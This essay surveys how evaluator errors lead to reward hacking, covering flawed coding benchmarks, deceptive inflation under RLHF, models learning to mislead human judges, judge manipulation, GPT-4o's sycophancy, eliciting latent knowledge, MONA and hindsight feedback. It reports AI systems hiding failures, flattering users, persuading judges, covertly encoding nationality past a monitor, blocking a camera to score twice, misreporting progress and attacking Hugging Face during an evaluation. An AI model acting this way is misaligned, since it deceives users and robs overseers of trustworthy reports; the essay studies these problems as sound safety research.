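By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

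The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one problem from the project pylint, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The human patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can complete the task and still fail the tests because it chose another name.

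In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. For example, one pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the same function. The benchmark shows the agent only one of these issues but tests for all three, so models often correctly fixed the issue they were shown but still failed.

Some models passed problems like these anyway, and OpenAI suspects that they had seen the answers. The projects are public, so their code often ends up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, though the issue doesn't explicitly require it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. Passing this task may therefore be better evidence that GPT-5.2 remembers Django's code than that it can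 fix an unfamiliar bug.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built in much the same way. In July 2026 it also published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers' review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. There may be more broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag, since nobody reviewed those.

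Some of these tasks were too easy rather than unfairly hard. Their tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents that reviewed the benchmark put the figure at only 4.1%.

The best model's score of 80.3% also shows that some broken tasks can be passed. The model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests may account for some of these passes. In the others, the model presumably guessed a hidden requirement or remembered it.

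### How both findings can be true

METR found the tests too lenient and OpenAI mostly found them too strict, a difference that was likely given the cases they examined. METR mainly reviewed patches that had passed, while OpenAI mainly looked at problems on which models kept failing.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the tests had rejected. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This is far below 59.4%, and the choice of problems can't fully explain the difference, because METR's 31 patches had also failed the tests.

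The two percentages differ partly because they measure different things. OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether the tests had rejected a particular patch that deserved merging. An agent can face an unfair test and still write a bad patch, especially if it runs on one of the older models in METR's study. If the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, OpenAI would count that as a wrongful rejection, but METR might not, because a maintainer might well refuse the patch too.

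METR's sample is also small and wasn't random. It had one case in 27, so the true share could plausibly be nearly 20%. And OpenAI's published examples of unfair tests come from pylint, SymPy and Django, none of which METR covered.

If the tests wrongly reject more patches than METR assumed, the models' maintainer scores should be somewhat higher and the gap is smaller than 24.2 points. But the share of approvals that are wrong stays the same, because it depends only on the patches that passed.

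Unfair tests matter more as models improve. OpenAI's 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves 40% of the benchmark fails 300 problems, so most of its failures must have some other cause. But a model that solves 80.9% fails only about 95, and unfair tests could cause most of those failures. For the stronger model, a failed test is therefore poor evidence that it did anything wrong. Passes don't become better evidence as models improve, because models may have memorised solutions and lenient tests still accept wrong code.

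### Is a merge what anyone wanted?

METR used the maintainers' decision as its reference standard, the best available judgement to check the tests against. Whether that decision also reflects the intended outcome depends on who set the task. The user who reported the bug wants it fixed, while maintainers also want code they can still understand and change in five years.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that could pass its tests and still not be what a maintainer wanted. FrontierCode is a benchmark meant to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch, and it comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. One task asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest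 directly to the same place. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer who wrote the task made this a reason to refuse the patch. The patch would pass a test of the program's present behaviour, and whether that is a false approval depends on whether the person who set the task cared about later changes.

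Maintainers can also merge patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Most of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the change made the program faster.

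Human patches have similar problems. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project had merged. Reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the original solutions, one of which had a security hole. Some of the 47 human patches in METR's study may have had similar faults, in which case the maintainers who rejected them were not simply being inconsistent.

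A refusal can also have little to do with the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes involving AI agents. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among the unmerged ones, but so were problems of timing and workflow.

Merge rates from everyday use are hard to compare with METR's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged 84.3% of pull requests from Claude and 73.5% of those from OpenAI's Codex. METR's maintainers would have merged about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, and a smaller share of all patches. In everyday use, people choose which tasks to give an agent, can ask it to revise its work, and needn't submit a patch they dislike. The higher rates may be due to these differences as much as to better models.

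No one seems to have directly replicated METR's study with models from 2026. FrontierCode comes closest. It combines tests with maintainers' written criteria, some of which a model judge applies, and gives no credit to a patch that fails any essential criterion. On the version from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted, so they don't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of Claude's patches. The tasks are also much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. To show whether the gap has narrowed, Cognition would have to report how many of the same patches pass the tests, regardless of the other criteria.

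## Why does training for approval widen the gap?

The evaluators described so far judged finished work, so their mistakes did not affect what the agents did. That changes when a company trains an agent on the evaluator's verdicts. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts a task many times, an evaluator scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the evaluator approves some kinds of failure, training makes those failures more likely too.

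The evaluator described earlier approves 38 of 40 successes and 12 of 60 failures. Training reinforces the 12 as strongly as the 38, because they all received the same approval. This does little harm if the 12 have nothing in common, because the agent's best way to gain approval is still to succeed more often. But the evaluator may have approved those 12 because the agent had hidden an error message. If this trick always works, hiding errors earns approval more reliably than succeeding does, and training can spread the habit to the other 48 failures. The false approval rate could then rise from 20% to nearly 100% without any change in the evaluator.

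Selection can have the same effect without any training. A developer who tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most approvals will tend to favour versions that hide errors. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for getting a high score without doing the task as intended, whether or not the agent means to deceive anyone.

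### An installation that fails quietly

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In one example, an agent installs software and a human evaluator reads the log, but the agent can send error messages somewhere the evaluator won't see them. The version below is simpler and uses made-up numbers.

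Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time, however the agent handles errors. A success is worth 1 to the user, and a failure that the agent reports is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −0.25, because the user carries on as if the software worked.

Successes and hidden failures both leave a clean log, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. The evaluator thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.8, so it values a clean log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.75.

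| | Agent that reports failures | Agent that hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = 0.50 |
| Judged value | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Average underestimation | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |

The honest agent is better, but the evaluator gives a higher score to the agent that hides failures, so training favours hiding them. The evaluator values each hidden failure at 0.75 when it is really worth −0.25, an overestimate of 1. Hidden failures occur in 40% of the runs, so the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.40.

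The evaluator's belief may have been reasonable when training began. It would be exactly right for an agent that hid 37.5% of its failures. In 100 runs, that agent would produce 60 successes and 15 hidden failures, so 80% of its 75 clean logs would be successes. Its true value and its judged value would both be 0.5625. But the agent can raise its score by hiding more failures, so training makes the belief wrong. Once the agent hides all its failures, only 60% of its clean logs are successes.

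### What must go wrong

An agent's *policy* is its way of choosing actions, and the *return* is the total value of a run. In the model Lang and colleagues use, the evaluator sees only some observations from the run, such as the log. From these, the evaluator forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible course of events. The *judged return* is the return the evaluator expects under that belief. The learning algorithm rests on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximise the judged return instead of the true one.

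A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its judged return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the amount by which the judged return falls short. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher judged return.
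- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return.

The agent that hides failures shows deceptive inflation. Overjustification is the opposite problem: the agent does worse work to remove the evaluator's doubts. Suppose an installation always succeeds and normally leaves nothing in the log. A silent success is worth 1, but the evaluator suspects a 30% chance that the agent skipped the installation, which would be worth 0, and so values the silent log at 0.7. The agent can prove its success by printing a long log that the user would rather not read, which lowers the true value to 0.9. The evaluator correctly values this run at 0.9, so the underestimation error falls from 0.3 to 0. Training favours the long log because the evaluator values it above the silent one, even though it makes the user worse off.

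Their main result, Theorem 4.5, is that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training for approval leads to the wrong policy. More exactly, a policy that maximises the judged return but not the true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximises the true return but not the judged one.

The proof is short. For any policy, on average,

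judged return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error.

Replacing the truly best policy with the one that looks best raises the judged return and lowers the true return, so the gap between them grows. Because this gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. More overestimation combined with a higher judged return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true return is called overjustification.

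The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, and that training uses unlimited comparisons from an evaluator who becomes more likely to choose the run with the higher judged return as the difference grows. It doesn't show that training for approval always goes wrong, since the policy that looks best may also be the best. It also doesn't give the size of the errors, although *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates Lang and colleagues' analysis as a lower bound. A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from evaluation errors as it loses in true return. In the installation example, hiding failures loses 0.10 in true return but gains 0.40 from evaluation errors.

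The model assumes that evaluators assign a probability to every possible course of events, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge people don't do. It also leaves out an agent's claims about how a run went, which seemed to sway the judges in Advani's study. And *RLHS* (2025) points out that the analysis doesn't follow users after the interaction ends, when much of the harm from a hidden failure would occur.

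### If the evaluator knew the policy

The errors average out if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons correctly from it. For an agent known to be honest, a clean log always means success and is worth 1, and clean logs appear in 60% of runs, so the agent's judged value is 0.60. For an agent known to hide every failure, a clean log means success only 60% of the time, so its judged value is 0.50. Both figures match the true values, and training would favour the honest agent.

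To remove the advantage of hiding failures, the evaluator has to value the same clean log differently depending on which agent produced it. Becoming more sceptical of clean logs in general isn't enough. Suppose the evaluator learns that only 60% of clean logs are successes and values every clean log at 0.50. The agent that hides failures scores 0.50, but the honest agent scores only 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. Hiding failures raises an agent's score as long as the evaluator values a clean log more than an admitted failure, which in this example is true unless it thinks that fewer than 20% of clean logs are successes.

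Lang and colleagues call full knowledge of the policy unrealistic. It is especially hard to get during training, because each update changes the policy. An evaluator who knew the policy and its effects wouldn't need the log, because they could work out the agent's average value without observing anything.

### Training to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They used two small, now old models. One answered questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark with its own tests.

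Human feedback was too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers trained the models on automatic substitutes. For QuALITY, they tried a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, which had learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers. For APPS, a program got the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only a few simple tests.

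People then judged the models' work on 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
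| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' correctness barely improved. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS (written as percentages in the paper), a relative increase of about 60% in both cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

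After RLHF, the wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which were similar to those used in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

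### Was the experiment fair?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this study and found serious problems. During training on QuALITY, the software cut most of each story, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't identify correct answers. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could learn little more than how to sound convincing.

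They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up, so training for approval improved the model's answers. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

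Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it. Some evaluators are in that position, but it's hard to see why anyone would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. The QuALITY results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they illustrate what can happen when the evaluator lacks the deciding fact and the agent can't succeed honestly.

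The APPS results hold up better. The software also cut about a third of the programming problems, and its limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect on APPS. Wen and colleagues also report that models trained on true correctness rather than approval improved, and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

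### Tests on newer models

More recent experiments have mostly used models as judges, which lets researchers control the evaluator's mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model released in 2025, on scores from a larger model that judged its answers against written criteria. They then added a flaw, a bonus for answers with an irrelevant feature, such as praise for the answer itself. They tracked the score with and without the bonus to see when the model began to exploit it.

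The table shows the results for training on instruction-following tasks. The last column gives the score on a separate test of the same skill.

| Training | Step at which reward hacking began | Score on separate test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7 |
| No bonus | – | 33.3 |
| Bonus for certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |

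Training with the ordinary judge made the model slightly better, while training with any of these flaws made it worse than at the start. The model exploited a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, answers with the rewarded words were slightly more likely to be good than other answers, while answers with self-praise were less likely to be good. Ordinary training would therefore have made the rewarded words more common even without the bonus.

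Wang and colleagues tested four flaws on each of two kinds of task, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. It did not appear when they rewarded blessings in instruction-following answers or a certain format in medical ones. They suggest that the model rarely produced these features by chance and so rarely received the bonus. If so, longer training might still have led to reward hacking. Because Wang and colleagues chose the flaws and the size of the bonus, the experiment doesn't show how often models exploit the flaws that judges already have.

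In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, without adding any flaws. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, which is the usual pattern. When the smaller judges did reason first, gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models very high scores, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. The researchers had already added an instruction to the judges' prompt to guard against manipulative answers.

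The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the default judge, a trained version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked it above much stronger models such as o4-mini. A second judge may therefore fail to detect reward hacking if it shares the first judge's weaknesses.

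The smaller judges' accuracy on existing answers also poorly predicted how they would perform in training. After fine-tuning, judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than those that didn't, yet training with the two kinds of judge produced very different models. This is probably because a fixed set of answers contains few of the manipulative ones that a model can learn to produce during training.

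RLHF can also make a model more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), it raised the share of answers with the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language. On political questions, for example, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8% and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 4.1%.

Not every study finds such an effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared models from before and after preference training and found no significant difference in how often they pretended to comply with harmful requests. But it used only six published models, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

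Agents may also change their behaviour in response to incentives in their instructions, without further training. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents whose instructions included such incentives gave deceptive reports more often, for example by presenting partial progress as completion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

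### The update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

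One of the changes was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much the ratings contributed on their own.

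*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the general mechanism, in which a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. In GPT-4o's case, the users' approval was probably sincere, but OpenAI wanted more than to please them in the moment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

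The same preference may also have affected the decision to release the update. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it was a poor way to detect that training on those ratings had gone wrong. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of its pre-release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

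## Can better feedback, or approval of something else, close the gap?

An obvious response to the GPT-4o update is to train on better ratings. Even if a developer could give feedback that was never wrong, the trained system would still meet cases that nobody had checked. Its behavior in those cases would depend on whether it had learned to give correct answers or the answers the evaluator would accept.

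### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system runs the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the security camera would show under each possible plan. People judge these predicted videos, and the system looks for a plan whose video they would like. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce a video that looks fine.

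The predictor can predict this video correctly only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. The developers could therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting honest answers about things the questioner can't see.

The developers can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weaker AI run the vault, because any tampering it attempted would be obvious on the video. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same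 score. Once a stronger AI finds a way to fool the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it's safe.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them. But a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and the researchers think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

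### Correct feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a proof. Its main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about temperature against the measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can only compare an answer about it with their own guess.

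They call an answer *honest* if the agent considers it the most likely one. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess instead. This is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator needn't be human.

Mistakes in the feedback can make simulating the evaluator the strategy that earns the most reward. Suppose the evaluator assumes that cold days are never sunny. On a cold, dry, still day, the agent gives sunshine a probability of 90%, but only the answer "not sunny" earns a reward. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward available, however conditions change.

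Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator knew the truth but made random mistakes 10% of the time, "sunny" would match the evaluator's verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so honesty would still be the better strategy.

Now suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. All the training reports might come from a summer when every warm day was sunny and every cool day was overcast, so the evaluator's rule always gave the right answer.

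| | Warm, sunny summer day (in training) | Cold, sunny winter day (after training) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's guess | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Honest agent | Sunny | Sunny |
| Evaluation simulator | Sunny | Not sunny |

Both agents earn full reward on every summer day, so their scores are identical. Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, generalises this to an evaluator that is never wrong in training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

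The proof compares two reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 for the true answer, and the other gives 1 for the answer the evaluator believes. When the evaluator is right, both functions give every answer the same reward, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. An agent that has in effect learned the second function will therefore lose no reward during training, and will answer incorrectly only when the evaluator is wrong.

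### What the impossibility result leaves open

Friedl and colleagues show that no strategy of this kind is certain to produce an honest agent, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title makes. The proof gives no probability for either outcome, so it doesn't establish that a dishonest agent is likely.

A lot depends on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions, but real training methods find some more easily than others. An evaluation simulator needs a model of the evaluator as well as of the weather, which might make it harder to learn. An honest agent has to translate its own representation of the world into human terms, and that might be harder still. Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which of the two ordinary training would find.

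The result also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour. A developer who could read an agent's beliefs from its internal workings might reward honesty directly. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this, but warn that current systems may not have beliefs anyone can interpret. Their model is too optimistic in one respect, because they assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

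Correct feedback is still useful because it removes the direct reward for copying the evaluator's mistakes. It should help most in the cases that would have fooled the evaluator. If the developers borrowed a sunshine recorder and added a few cold, sunny days to the training data, an agent that copied the old rule would lose reward. But an agent that predicted the verdicts of an evaluator with a sunshine recorder would keep its reward, and it would repeat the recorder's errors.

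### Approving the step instead of the result

Another remedy is to change what the evaluator approves. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly after some thought. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer considers good, whether or not those moves win the game.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method with a similar aim. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it, while MONA gives credit only for what the overseer can foresee:

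ordinary credit = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Suppose an agent can switch off a log in its first step to hide a failure in its fifth. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because it leads to a high score later. MONA reinforces it only if switching off the log looks useful to the overseer at the time. An overseer who sees no point in the step can withhold approval without recognising the trick. This is the method's main attraction, because most other remedies need someone to notice that something is wrong.

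Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, ten tests on ten primes are all correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them. The model's measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

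In the second setting, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, yet the monitor detected almost no mentions of it.

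The model trained without MONA had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, its summary praised a low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with identical figures, it warned that she had very little left to spend. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

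The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In the third setting, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a simple grid. A camera is meant to end the task after the first box, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can score twice. Agents that took enough future rewards into account learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

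These experiments show that the method can work, but not how often it would be needed. The researchers designed each setting to allow a multi-step trick. The two settings with language models had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

### The overseer's foresight as the limit

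In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably never find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. An agent trained this way can do better than its overseer, since people can recognise a good plan they couldn't have thought of. But it has no incentive to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see.

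In the grid experiment, the researchers tested the effect of poor foresight by adding noise to the approval signal and varying how many future steps the agent took into account. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the task well, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some settings still gave good performance without blocking the camera, though someone has to find those settings.

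An obvious way to improve the overseer's foresight is to try the action and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and using the resulting score as the approval. The reward hacking came back, with the model learning to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

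The main objection to MONA is that the evaluator's approval is still the target. MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. In the installation example from Lang and colleagues, a single command that hides error messages would be enough if the evaluator approved of the clean log. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has a reason to persuade the overseer that its next action is good.

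Their answer is to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That seems right for a booking agent that makes one change at a time. It's less clear how this would work for a system that can write a thousand lines of code in one step, and they say the limit on step size could be severe for very capable systems.

The paper, from January 2025, did not recommend the method for the AI systems of that time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. Part of the reason was that people were using AI agents for relatively low-stakes work.

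### Asking after the consequences are known

Evaluators can be wrong when they predict how advice will turn out, so it might be better not to ask them for a prediction. *RLHS* proposes collecting feedback only after the evaluator has seen the results of the advice. Since developers can't expose people to thousands of bad purchases, a language model simulates the user's decision and its result.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who couldn't see the details of the products. A typical customer needed a television with 8K resolution. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's need scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score was 1.

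Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, learned to please customers when it trained on ratings they gave at the end of the conversation. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value to the customer was −0.71. In one example, the model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it instead trained on ratings that customers gave after learning whether the product met their need, its average rating was only 0.41, but the average value to the customer rose to 0.18.

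The researchers then had 200 people try two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, yet they rated it about as highly as the other one. Their immediate ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

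The best argument for simulation is that it needn't be very accurate. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot said about the product, the chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulated result. With the small Llama-2 model itself as the simulator, the value to the customer was still positive, at 0.12.

There is also a theorem about how long to wait. Suppose an evaluator compares two courses of action after seeing *N* steps of their consequences. The estimated difference between them then differs from the true difference by at most

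γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50.

Simulating consequences deals with those that are late, but not with those that stay hidden. A customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. Someone whose software failed to install may never connect the missing program with a later problem, and a simulator can't reveal a fault that nobody has described to it. The experiment avoided this difficulty because the researchers had written the list of product features themselves, so they had, in effect, an answer key.

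Even in the shop, participants in the study with real people learned whether an item met their need only if they bought it. If a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase, the second rating would not have reflected this.

### Before or after?

Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight is riskier than foresight for very capable systems, because an evaluator who waits for the consequences gives the agent a reason to influence what the evaluator will see. They cite their loan experiment as an example. They would rather use foresight and deal with single-step tricks by other means.

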